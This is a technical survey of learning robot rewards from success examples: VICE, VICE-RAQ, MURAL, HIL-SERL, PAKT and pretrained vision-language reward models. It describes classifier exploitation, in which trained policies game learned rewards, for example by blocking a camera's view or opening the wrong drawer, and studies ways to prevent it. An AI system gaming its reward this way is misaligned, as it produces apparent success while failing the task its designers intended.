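The hard part is choosing the failures. Suppose the successes are photographs of a shelved book and the failures are images from an arm that moves at random. The random arm mostly moves the book around in mid-air, so the network can separate the two sets by whether the book is near the shelf. It may then give a high score to an arm that presses the book flat against the front of the shelf, because the failures included no images like this.

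Reinforcement learning can find such errors even when they are rare. A classifier that wrongly scores one image in a thousand as a success is excellent by ordinary standards, but Singh and colleagues trained their book robot for about 19,000 steps, enough to produce about 19 such errors by chance. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to those images more likely. Once the policy spends most of its time in these states, the classifier is wrong most of the time, a failure called classifier exploitation.

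According to Singh and colleagues, how much the policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on the failure examples, and only a set that covers the entire state space prevents it. On their real robot, a policy trained with a fixed classifier failed all ten trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth and shelving a book.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, give examples of robots exploiting learned rewards. They trained reward models on images labelled with the true reward, then froze the models and trained simulated robots on them. One arm, which had to lift a banana-shaped object, dropped it but kept receiving a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. Another arm had to stack cubes but instead blocked the camera's view of every object. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving. Using the lowest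 prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states it reached.

Frozen classifiers are still used. *PAKT* (2026) describes a robot learning system whose success classifier uses about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. Including near misses reduces false positives, but someone has to anticipate them before training starts.

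Larger reward models, which score camera images against a written instruction, have the same weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the score from a frozen model, Robometer, as the reward. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the policies trained with Robometer failed this way in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy.

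Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall rate was still high because most failures made little progress and scored low. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, found a similar error in a competing model, RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot handled something other than the target bowl.

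### The VICE loop

VICE doesn't rely on a person to anticipate the near misses. It takes its negatives from whatever the policy currently does:

1. Collect success examples, each consisting of a state and an action.
2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the success examples from the policy's data.
4. Update the policy under the chosen query, using the event probability that the discriminator has learned, then return to step 2.

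If the arm starts pressing the book against the front of the shelf, images of that position become negatives in the next round of training. The discriminator then lowers its score for them, so the policy has to reach a different position to get a high reward.

Each example must include an action because the discriminator's formula contains the policy's probability of that action. A photograph records no action, so Singh and colleagues later sampled an action from the current policy for each photograph. This doesn't change the end point of training, because by then the policy should choose actions as the expert would.

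### The likelihood gradient

Fu and colleagues derive the loop from maximum likelihood. They treat the examples as samples of states and actions from moments when the event happened, and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make these samples most probable. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)\big]$$

By Bayes' rule, $p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)$ is the event probability $p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)$ times a fixed reference distribution over states and actions, divided by a normalising constant. The reference distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

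$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)\big]$$

Reducing the loss raises the event probability at the success examples and lowers it at the states and actions that the model associates with success. Without the term that lowers it, the learner could fit the examples perfectly by giving every state an event probability of 1. The gradient has the same structure as in maximum-entropy IRL.

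The policy supplies the model samples needed for the second term. Updating the policy under a query brings its trajectories closer to those in which the event happens as the query requires. Fu and colleagues prove, for all three queries, that the mismatch between whole trajectories is at least as large as the mismatch between the individual states and actions in the gradient. Reducing the trajectory mismatch therefore lowers the upper limit on the state-action mismatch.

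### The discriminator and its reward

VICE borrows its discriminator from AIRL. Writing $p$ for the learned event probability and $\pi$ for the policy's probability of the action, it is

$$D=\frac{p}{p+\pi}$$

Suppose that in some state the learned event probability for an action is 0.2 and the policy takes this action with probability 0.05. The discriminator's output is $0.2/(0.2+0.05)=0.8$. The reward for the action is

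$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx1.39$$

We get the same number from $\log p-\log\pi$, which is $-1.61+3.00$. Suppose the policy learns to take the action more often, until $\pi$ reaches 0.2. Then $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. The event probability is still 0.2, so the whole drop in reward comes from the entropy bonus, $-\log\pi$.

The formula also determines how strongly each sample changes the discriminator. A success example raises $\log p$ with weight $1-D$, and a sample from the policy lowers it with weight $D$. Suppose the discriminator gives the book pressed against the shelf an event probability of 0.9, and the policy takes the action that puts it there with probability 0.1. Then $D$ is 0.9, so each such sample lowers $\log p$ with almost full weight. No success example shows the book in this position, so nothing raises $\log p$ again. When the book is in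 the slot, success examples raise $\log p$ and policy samples lower it, and the two effects balance when $D$ reaches 0.5.

Fu, Luo and Levine connect this to the likelihood gradient in their work on AIRL. If the policy is optimal for the current reward, the discriminator's gradient is the likelihood gradient with reweighted samples. In practice the policy improves only a little in each round, so the two gradients match approximately during training.

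### A reviewer's objection

A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Fu and colleagues saw "a big gap between theory and practice". In the theorem for the ALL query, the reward is the logarithm of the event probability, but the algorithm uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$. If $D$ estimates the event probability, as the output of an ordinary success classifier does, the two rewards differ. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether the discriminator depended on the policy. After reading the reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score.

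The worked example answers most of the reviewer's objection, which would be right if $D$ were the output of an ordinary classifier. The event probability stays at 0.2 while $D$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so $D$ isn't an estimate of the event probability. Because the formula for $D$ includes the policy's probability, the algorithm's reward equals $\log p-\log\pi$, which is the theorem's reward plus the entropy bonus.

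The answer is less complete for the ANY query. The likelihood determines $p$ only up to a constant factor, which Fu and colleagues absorb into a learned constant. Under ALL, an error in this factor adds the same amount to the reward at every step, which makes no difference when attempts have a fixed length. The formula for ANY also uses $1-p$, so the size of $p$ matters. If the true event probability is 0.1 per step, the chance of at least one event in ten steps is 65%. If the learned value is four times too high, the calculated chance is 99%, and the agent has very little to gain by improving.

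### The approximation that remains

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge another gap. The full discriminator should compare how often a state and action occur together among successes with how often they occur together under the policy. The frequency under the policy is the policy's probability of the action times how often the policy visits the state. VICE replaces the visit frequency with a uniform one, which cancels out of the formula. But the negatives still come from the states the policy visits, so they are a biased sample.

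We can work out the effect for the best possible discriminator. With equal numbers of success examples and policy samples, it learns

$$p(s,a)\;\propto\;\frac{\text{frequency of }(s,a)\text{ among the success examples}}{\text{frequency with which the policy visits }s}$$

If the policy visits a state five times as often as the uniform distribution would, the learned event probability there is too low by a factor of five, and the reward is lower by $\ln 5\approx1.6$. The learned reward therefore favours successful states that the policy seldom visits. This can help exploration, but the reward for a given state also shifts as the policy changes. A related problem is that the numerator depends on which successes the person supplied, as *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) points out.

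### IRL as the ALL case

Fu and colleagues describe VICE as a generalisation of IRL, with IRL as the ALL case. The claim rests on what they assume about the data under each query:

| Query | Assumed source of the examples | Example for the book task |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | Every step of attempts in which the event always holds | A full recording of an expert shelving a book |
| AT | The chosen step of attempts in which the event holds at that step | The scene at the end of the shift |
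| ANY | The first step at which the event happens | The moment the book enters the slot |

If the event is "the expert is behaving as intended", it happens at every step of a demonstration, even while the arm is still reaching for the book, so every recorded state and action is a positive example. The average over these steps is the expert's occupancy measure, which GAIL also tries to match. With full demonstrations and the ALL query, the VICE loop is the same as AIRL with an unrestricted reward. Under AT and ANY, the event needs to hold at only one step, so the expert can leave out the rest.

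The experiments don't follow the ALL assumption. Fu and colleagues gave every version of VICE only success states, including the versions trained under ALL. An agent that starts three metres from its goal cannot be in a success state at every step, so it cannot reproduce data made up only of success states. In these experiments, ALL is better understood as an instruction to reach the goal quickly and stay there.

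### Results on three simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues tested the learned events on three tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze to a goal using 64-by-64-pixel overhead images, and the learner received 1,000 success examples. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal three metres away, and the learner received 500 examples. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal using images and its joint angles and speeds, and the learner received 10,000 examples.

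The experiment compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. A third agent had information the other two lacked, because it learned from the true event, receiving a reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the final distance to the goal, averaged over five random seeds, with the spread in parentheses. Lower is better.

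| Query | Task | VICE | Fixed classifier | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | Maze | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| ALL | Ant | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| ALL | Pusher | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| ANY | Maze | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| ANY | Ant | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| ANY | Pusher | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

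VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task, but the evidence is much stronger on Ant and Pusher than on Maze, where the gap between the two methods is smaller than the spread in results. With the fixed classifier and the ANY query, the ant ended farther from the goal on average than it had started. The choice of query made little difference to VICE on any of the tasks.

On Pusher, VICE also clearly beat the true binary reward and did about as well as the hand-written shaped reward. Fu and colleagues attribute its advantage over the binary reward to reward shaping. The learned event probability changes gradually, so its logarithm rewards partial progress, while the binary reward gives no guidance outside the goal region. In the small maze, where the point can find the goal without such guidance, the binary reward did better than VICE.

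On Ant, the advantage over the binary reward is less certain. The binary reward's spread of 1.35 under ALL is larger than the gap of 0.97 between the averages, which suggests that the binary reward worked for some seeds and failed for others. The shaping explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from the effect of the bonus for rarely visited states, which could also have helped the policy explore. Unlike potential-based shaping, a learned event probability isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

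The paper doesn't compare VICE with IRL from full demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost when an expert supplies only the finished result, or how many success examples are as useful as one demonstration. The savings in effort are also smaller than they sound, since 10,000 success images is a lot for a person to collect. On Ant and Pusher, training ran for 1,000 iterations with batches of 10,000 samples, or about ten million samples, which is far too many for most real robots.

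### When the policy's successes become negatives

Using the policy's own data as negatives creates a new problem once the policy starts to succeed. When a robot shelves the book correctly, VICE still labels the resulting images as negatives. With unlimited examples this does no harm, because the positives' upward push on $D$ balances the negatives' downward push at $D=0.5$, leaving the event probability unchanged.

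With 80 photographs, the discriminator may learn to separate the two sets by something other than success. If the person took the photographs in the morning and the robot practises in the evening, the discriminator can tell the two sets apart by the light. It then gives every evening image a low score, even one of a correctly shelved book, so the robot no longer gets a higher reward for succeeding than for failing.

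In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on GAIL, which labels data in the same way. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". To diagnose the problem, they used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the negative examples, but never gave that reward to the agent.

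They also tested a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen instruction and uses the pair as a negative example. An episode that reaches the yellow key succeeds at the original instruction but almost certainly fails at "pick up the box". A second discriminator, trained to recognise unfinished demonstrations, supplies part of the reward. The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000 for the first task.

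| Task | GAIL | GAIL, successful negatives removed | GAIL, instructions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object by location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, plain GAIL reached 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%. This fits the explanation, since a discriminator has more trouble memorising irrelevant details of a larger set. Swapping instructions requires several tasks, so a robot that only shelves one book would need others to practise. The size of the effect may differ for VICE, because the experiments used GAIL with full demonstrations and VICE has a different discriminator.

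### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's remedy works with a single task. They argue that the discriminator should treat the policy's data as *unlabelled* instead of negative, because the data include both successes and failures. Learning a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples is an established problem in statistics, and its solution relies on an estimate of how many of the unlabelled examples are positive.

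Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the policy's data. Let $R^1(P)$ be the average loss from labelling the success examples as successes, and $R^0(P)$ the average loss from labelling them as failures. Let $R^0(U)$ be the average loss from labelling the unlabelled data as failures. The total loss is

$$R=\eta R^1(P)+\big[R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)\big]$$

The term in brackets estimates the loss on the true failures. It starts with the loss on all the unlabelled data and subtracts the part that comes from hidden successes, using the success examples to estimate that part.

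Suppose 30% of the policy's images show success, and a good classifier gives successes a score of 0.9 and failures a score of 0.1. With the standard logarithmic loss, a success labelled as a failure has a loss of 2.30, and a failure labelled as a failure has a loss of 0.11. The average over the policy's images is $0.3\times2.30+0.7\times0.11\approx0.76$. An ordinary discriminator is trained to reduce this whole amount, and giving the robot's successes low scores reduces it. The correction subtracts $0.3\times2.30=0.69$ and leaves about 0.07, so lowering those scores would do little to reduce the loss.

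A neural network can abuse the correction by memorising the success examples. If it scores them at 0.9999, labelling them as failures costs 9.21 each, and the term in brackets becomes $0.76-0.3\times9.21\approx-2.0$. An average loss cannot be negative, so this is a sign of overfitting. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops counting any reduction below a small negative limit $-\beta$:

$$\tilde R=\eta R^1(P)+\max\big(-\beta,\;R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)\big)$$

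The corrected form of GAIL was tested on the walking, lifting and stacking tasks, with five runs each and demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. All methods did nearly as well as the expert on walking. On lifting, the corrected version came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL, even though GAIL also used heavy data augmentation to prevent overfitting. On stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected new ones from the same expert, while the corrected discriminator accepted both.

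The main weakness is the choice of $\eta$, which should grow as the policy improves but which Xu and Denil keep fixed. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the discriminator reject too much, and higher values made it accept failures. They found a good value by searching, which is easy in a simulator where the true reward is available. A designer who has only photographs would have to judge the resulting policies by eye.

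The same correction can limit how much the policy exploits a frozen reward model. The positives are the states on which the reward model was trained, the policy's data are again unlabelled, and the discriminator learns where the reward model's predictions are reliable. The agent receives the predicted reward in reliable states and 0 elsewhere. On the lifting task, this version performed about as well as training on the true reward, and the reward fell to 0 as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. The method requires rewards that are never negative. If the rewards were log-probabilities, which are at most 0, unreliable states would receive the highest possible reward.

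Xu and Denil did not apply their correction to VICE, and combining the two would change what the discriminator's output means. A discriminator trained on positive and unlabelled data estimates the probability of success, which is what the NeurIPS reviewer had assumed VICE's discriminator estimates. The reward that fits the theorem would then be $\log D$, with the entropy bonus added separately.

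## Training robots with few success examples

VICE needed more data than a person with one robot can supply. For the simulated pushing task, Fu and colleagues used 10,000 success examples, each with an image and an action, and about ten million practice steps. The book robot took about 19,000 steps in three hours. At that pace, ten million steps would take more than two months of continuous practice.

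Singh and colleagues trained the book robot with VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries), a version of VICE that reduces all three requirements and adds questions for a person to answer. In one place they estimate that VICE usually needs about 50,000 examples when the states are images, five times as many as Fu and colleagues used for pushing. In another, they give the number as several thousand.

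### Reusing data and smoothing the classifier

The original VICE algorithm is on-policy, so each update uses fresh data from the current policy and then discards it. VICE-RAQ uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It keeps every practice step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so one motion of the arm can contribute to many updates. The algorithm computes rewards from the latest classifier each time it draws a sample instead of storing them in the buffer, because the classifier keeps changing.

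The discriminator takes its negatives from the same buffer. In principle, these should come from the current policy, so older data would need importance weights to correct for how often the current policy would produce it. Singh and colleagues omit the weights, citing earlier work that found them unnecessary in adversarial IRL. Keeping old data may even help, because the discriminator continues to train on failures the policy no longer produces and is less likely to start classifying them as successes.

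The photographs no longer need actions, since VICE-RAQ samples these from the current policy, and the learned reward depends only on the image.

Another change concerns the shape of the reward. A neural network can separate successes from failures with a sharp boundary, so that every image short of success gets nearly the same low score and the robot has no slope to follow. Mixup, a standard technique for training classifiers, smooths this boundary by blending pairs of images and their labels:

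$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $s_i$ shows a shelved book, with label 1, and $s_j$ shows a book in mid-air, with label 0. With $\lambda=0.7$, the network is given a blend of 70% of the first image and 30% of the second, and is trained to output 0.7. Singh and colleagues sampled $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1. In simulation, mixup greatly helped a robot open a door and pick up a ball, but slightly hurt its performance at pushing a mug.

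### Which state to show the person

At fixed intervals, VICE-RAQ takes the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those the robot has visited since the last question, and asks the person whether it shows success. A common rule in active learning, the study of which data to label, is instead to choose the state about which the classifier is most uncertain.

Suppose the robot has produced three images since it last asked for a label. The classifier scores an arm in mid-air at 0.02, a book halfway into a slot at 0.5, and a book pressed against the front of the shelf at 0.97. The corresponding rewards are $\log 0.02=-3.91$, $\log 0.5=-0.69$ and $\log 0.97=-0.03$, so training pushes the policy towards the front of the shelf. Labelling the image of the book pressed against the shelf corrects the mistake that the policy is about to exploit. The half-inserted book has the most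 uncertain score, but labelling it would improve the classifier's accuracy on states where the policy may not stay. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the most uncertain images, which did not work very well.

This argument applies most directly to RAQ without VICE, which adds both "yes" and "no" answers to the training set. When the two methods are combined, a "no" changes nothing because the image is already among the negatives. Only a "yes" helps, and the highest-scoring images are the most likely to get one.

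Those answers also counteract the effect of using the robot's own successes as negatives. If the original photographs show morning light and the robot practises in the evening, a confirmed image adds evening light to the positives. The same image stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but with little weight. With 80 photographs, 20 confirmed images and 19,000 buffered steps, if the discriminator's training samples come equally from both sets, each confirmed image will appear as a positive 190 times as often as it appears as a negative.

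Under this rule, the robot rarely asks about a success that the classifier scores low. If every photograph shows the left-hand slot and the classifier gives the right-hand slot 0.05, the robot may never ask about the right-hand slot, even though the person would accept it too.

### Results on the real robot

Singh and colleagues tested four methods on a real robot arm, starting with 80 success images for each task. "VICE alone" in the table is their version of VICE with replayed data and sampled actions, which they used because the original would have been too slow. The percentages are success rates over ten trials.

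| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | Queries alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps, about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps, about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in a slot | 19,000 steps, about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the states. Neither queries nor VICE was reliable without the other. Queries alone failed on the bookshelf task, where 75 labels were evidently too few for the classifier to learn to recognize failure, and VICE alone failed at pushing.

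Ten trials are too few to determine the success rates precisely. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time. The table also doesn't show how much the result would change if the robot trained again from scratch. The simulated experiments do show this variation, because each method was trained five times, with only 10 starting examples per task. VICE-RAQ solved the door task in nearly every run, while VICE alone and queries alone each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE alone solved the simulated pushing task in all five runs, so its complete failure at pushing on the real arm is surprising, and Singh and colleagues do not explain it.

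In the same simulations, robots trained with a reward computed from the true state, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, failed in most runs of the door and ball tasks. Robots trained with the learned reward did better, although that reward was less accurate, presumably because its smooth score guided them before their first success.

### Classifiers that guide exploration

Mixup makes the score smooth but does not ensure that it rises along a route the robot can take to the goal. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows how classifier rewards can fail in a maze with a zigzag corridor. A classifier trained until it fits the data perfectly gives almost no reward outside the goal. Stopping training early or penalising large weights produces a slope, but the slope can lead through a wall. The VICE agent followed such a slope and got stuck at a place close to the goal in a straight line but far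 from it along the corridor.

MURAL's remedy is a classifier that stays undecided about states it has little evidence on. To score a state, it asks how easily each answer could be made to fit:

1. Add the state to the data with the label "success", retrain, and note the probability $p_1$ that the new classifier gives to success there.
2. Add it with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and note the probability $p_0$ that this classifier gives to failure.
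3. Use $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the reward.

A state unlike anything in the data fits either label, so $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both near 1 and the reward is near 0.5. A state that resembles many known failures is hard to fit with the label "success", so its reward is low. This method, called conditional normalized maximum likelihood, comes from information theory.

If the classifier learns a separate number for each state, the result has a simple formula. Let $G$ be the number of times the state appears among the success examples and $N$ the number of times the policy has visited it. Then

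$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

A state with no visits and no examples gets a score of 1/2. The score falls to 1/10 after 8 visits and 1/100 after 98, so the agent earns less reward for returning to places it has searched without success. Exploration bonuses based on visit counts work in much the same way. A goal state with 10 examples and 10 visits also scores 1/2, so this agent would not favour the goal over an unvisited corner. A neural network does better because it generalises, giving states that resemble the success examples a higher score than equally unfamiliar states that do not.

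Retraining twice for every state is far too slow. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, or more than four hours for 1,000 practice steps. They therefore use meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single training step approximates the full retraining. This cut the time for 1,000 practice steps to between 39 and 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

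With 150 success examples per task, MURAL learned faster than VICE on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot hand. VICE was still slower when given a separate bonus for novelty. By the end of training, MURAL had covered only about 70% of one maze, which suggests that the success examples guided its exploration. When Li and colleagues scrambled the maze's coordinates so that neighbouring positions no longer had similar numbers, MURAL still solved it in most runs, as the counting formula predicts, but performed worse than before.

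These experiments were all in simulation, and the classifier received positions and joint angles instead of camera images. Images with similar pixels can show different amounts of progress, so the slope could again mislead the robot. Exploration is also risky on hardware, because a high reward for unfamiliar states will send an arm to places nobody has checked for safety.

### Demonstrations beside a success classifier

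Robotics took a different route to the exploration problem and brought demonstrations back. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL. Its developers set up a task as follows:

1. Steer the robot by remote control and collect about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, which takes around five minutes.
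2. Train a classifier on them. The reward is 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise.
3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
4. Let the robot practise while a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.

The system keeps demonstrations in one buffer and practice in another, and each training batch takes half its data from each. Corrections go into both buffers, so they have more influence than ordinary practice steps.

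The classifier determines what counts as success, and the demonstrations only show the learner where rewards can be found. In IRL, the demonstrations would define the reward. Here, the demonstrator can be slow or clumsy without teaching the robot to prefer slow, clumsy motions. Discounting makes earlier successes worth more, so the learned policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for policies that imitated human data.

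The tasks were harder than shelving a book and included inserting a memory module into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on every individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most and 6 hours for the timing belt. The imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate, with a similar number of demonstrations and corrections on most tasks.

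Luo and colleagues then removed the human help on three tasks. The version without corrections received 200 demonstrations to compensate.

| Task | Neither | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier's reward alone was useless on these tasks because a robot that never succeeds by chance never receives it. Corrections helped most on tasks where the robot had to react to contact while moving. They made no difference to the flip, which is largely a single planned motion.

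### Why fixed classifiers now work

HIL-SERL and the baseline that failed all 30 trials on Singh and colleagues' robot both train their classifiers before practice begins. The reported accuracy of HIL-SERL's classifier, more than 95%, does not explain the difference in results. If a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of failure images and its errors are independent, the robot will receive at least one false reward in 78% of attempts that last 150 steps.

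Several other differences could explain it. Luo and colleagues collect extra images wherever the classifier accepts failures or rejects successes, so a person does by hand what VICE's discriminator does automatically. They use a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and they crop the images to the area that matters. Demonstrations and corrections also keep the robot near states the classifier has seen, and the person watching can stop it from settling into a false success. No experiment separates these possible causes. Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation methods and other ways of using demonstrations, but not with VICE-RAQ.

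Making the reward 1 or 0 probably helps too. Suppose a classifier scores an empty slot at 0.01, a half-inserted memory module at 0.7 and a fully inserted one at 0.95. With a logarithmic reward, the rewards are −4.61, −0.36 and −0.05, so inserting the module halfway gives 93% of the possible improvement, and a policy may well settle there. With a threshold of 0.85, the reward is 0 for the half-inserted module and 1 for the fully inserted one. The threshold also removes all guidance on the way to success, so it works only because the demonstrations supply that guidance.

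*PAKT*, a later robot learning system, follows the same recipe and uses this threshold. It has a separate classifier for each of its four assembly tasks, because success looks different in each. A person steers the robot and holds down a button while the part is correctly in place. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. The classifiers stay frozen throughout reinforcement learning.

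PAKT instead contributes a controller that moves the arm more accurately and lets the person guide it by hand. It needed 62% to 86% less intervention than HIL-SERL. On the memory module task, it succeeded 98% of the time and HIL-SERL 88%, averaged over five training runs. The original HIL-SERL experiments reported 100% on this task, so HIL-SERL's near-perfect rates do not necessarily carry over to another laboratory. One trained operator, who knew which system was running, gave all the demonstrations and corrections, and the other three tasks had only one training run each.

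Other work builds on the same combination. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks with 20 demonstrations, adds human corrections made with a 3D mouse, and uses HIL-SERL as a baseline. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that researchers now also use human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions into robot motions. It criticises these methods for learning the whole task by reinforcement learning and for accounting too little for changes in the camera images.

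### Pretrained reward models

Training a separate classifier for each task requires new images every time. Singh and colleagues identified this as a limitation of VICE-RAQ, which shares nothing between tasks. Pretrained reward models address it with one vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, trained to judge many tasks from written instructions. *Large Reward Models* (2026) proposes reward models of this kind and cites several others from the preceding months, including Robo-Dopamine and Robometer.

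*RoboReward* (2026) introduced a training set, two reward models and a benchmark of real robot recordings with human-checked labels. The larger model was the most accurate of the 22 tested, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Models that were more accurate on the benchmark also produced better policies, in simulation and on real robots. But the general-purpose models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes, and even small reward errors affected how much the policy improved. Judging progress on long, multi-stage tasks remains an open problem.

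The earlier drawer experiments qualify the claim that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness. Robometer usually ranked successes above failures, but it did barely better than chance when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, and reinforcement learning made that failure more common. A more accurate model is better on average, but the average can hide the one kind of error that a particular policy will learn to exploit. Anyone using a pretrained model still needs recordings of likely mistakes on the task at hand, and collecting them is much of the work of training a separate classifier.

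### What current systems keep from VICE

HIL-SERL keeps the central idea of VICE, in which a person shows the finished result, a classifier learns to recognise it, and reinforcement learning finds a way to reach it. Its learning algorithm also keeps an entropy bonus. Luo and colleagues describe its objective as maximising the probability of success in each attempt, which is close to the ANY query if the attempt ends at the first success.

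These systems have mostly dropped the adversarial part. Neither HIL-SERL nor PAKT trains a discriminator against the policy, puts the policy's action probabilities into the classifier, or uses the logarithm of the event probability as the reward. A person now supplies the negative examples and does much of the exploration.

| | VICE | VICE-RAQ | MURAL | HIL-SERL | PAKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
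| Success examples | 500 to 10,000 | 80, plus confirmed images | 150 | About 200 | About 1,500 |
| Source of negatives | Current policy | All practice so far | All practice so far | Person | Person, with near misses |
| Classifier changes during practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | Log-probability | Log-probability | Calibrated probability | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Other human help | None | 25 to 75 answers | None | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections | 20 demonstrations, corrections |

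This trade makes sense in a factory, where a trained operator can spend two hours on a task that the robot will repeat thousands of times. VICE-RAQ requires much less from the person, who never has to control the arm. It is still the better fit for someone at home who can take photographs and answer questions but cannot steer a robot, although nobody has shown that it can handle tasks as precise as inserting a memory module.

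### Practical choices

The number of success images can overstate how many different successes they show. HIL-SERL's 200 positives come from about ten recordings, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they show roughly ten successes. Eighty separate photographs may contain more variety than 1,500 video frames. The examples should cover every acceptable arrangement, such as each open slot, and vary irrelevant details, such as lighting and gripper position. To check this, the designer can hold back some successes from another day. If the classifier scores them much lower than the ones it trained on, the training examples are too few or too similar. If the robot uses only one of several open slots, the cause may be the same, or that slot may simply be the nearest.

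For a fixed classifier, the negatives should include the mistakes that look most like success, such as a part not fully seated, a part in the wrong slot, or a hand or gripper hiding the view. If the reward keeps rising but a person watching sees no more successes than before, the classifier may be rewarding failures, and it should be retrained with frames of those failures labeled as negatives. A discriminator that learns during practice can make the opposite error. If the robot succeeds more often but the scores of its successes fall, the discriminator has started to treat them as failures, and it needs confirmed successes from the robot's own practice as positive examples.

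A threshold of 0.85 suited PAKT's classifiers, but a score of 0.85 from another network may mean something different. The recorded demonstrations offer an easy way to set the threshold, since each should earn a reward at the end and none before. A threshold that is too low rewards the robot for half-inserted parts, while one that is too high gives it no reward when it finishes the task, so it keeps moving a part that was already in place.

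Singh and colleagues set the interval between questions by dividing the expected length of training by the number of answers they were willing to give. A long run of "no" answers means that the robot has not yet reached the goal. In VICE-RAQ the robot learns nothing from them, so a demonstration or an easier starting position would be a better use of the person's time. If the rejected images all show the same mistake, the policy is probably exploiting the classifier. If the person keeps answering "yes" to similar images, the questions can be spaced further apart.

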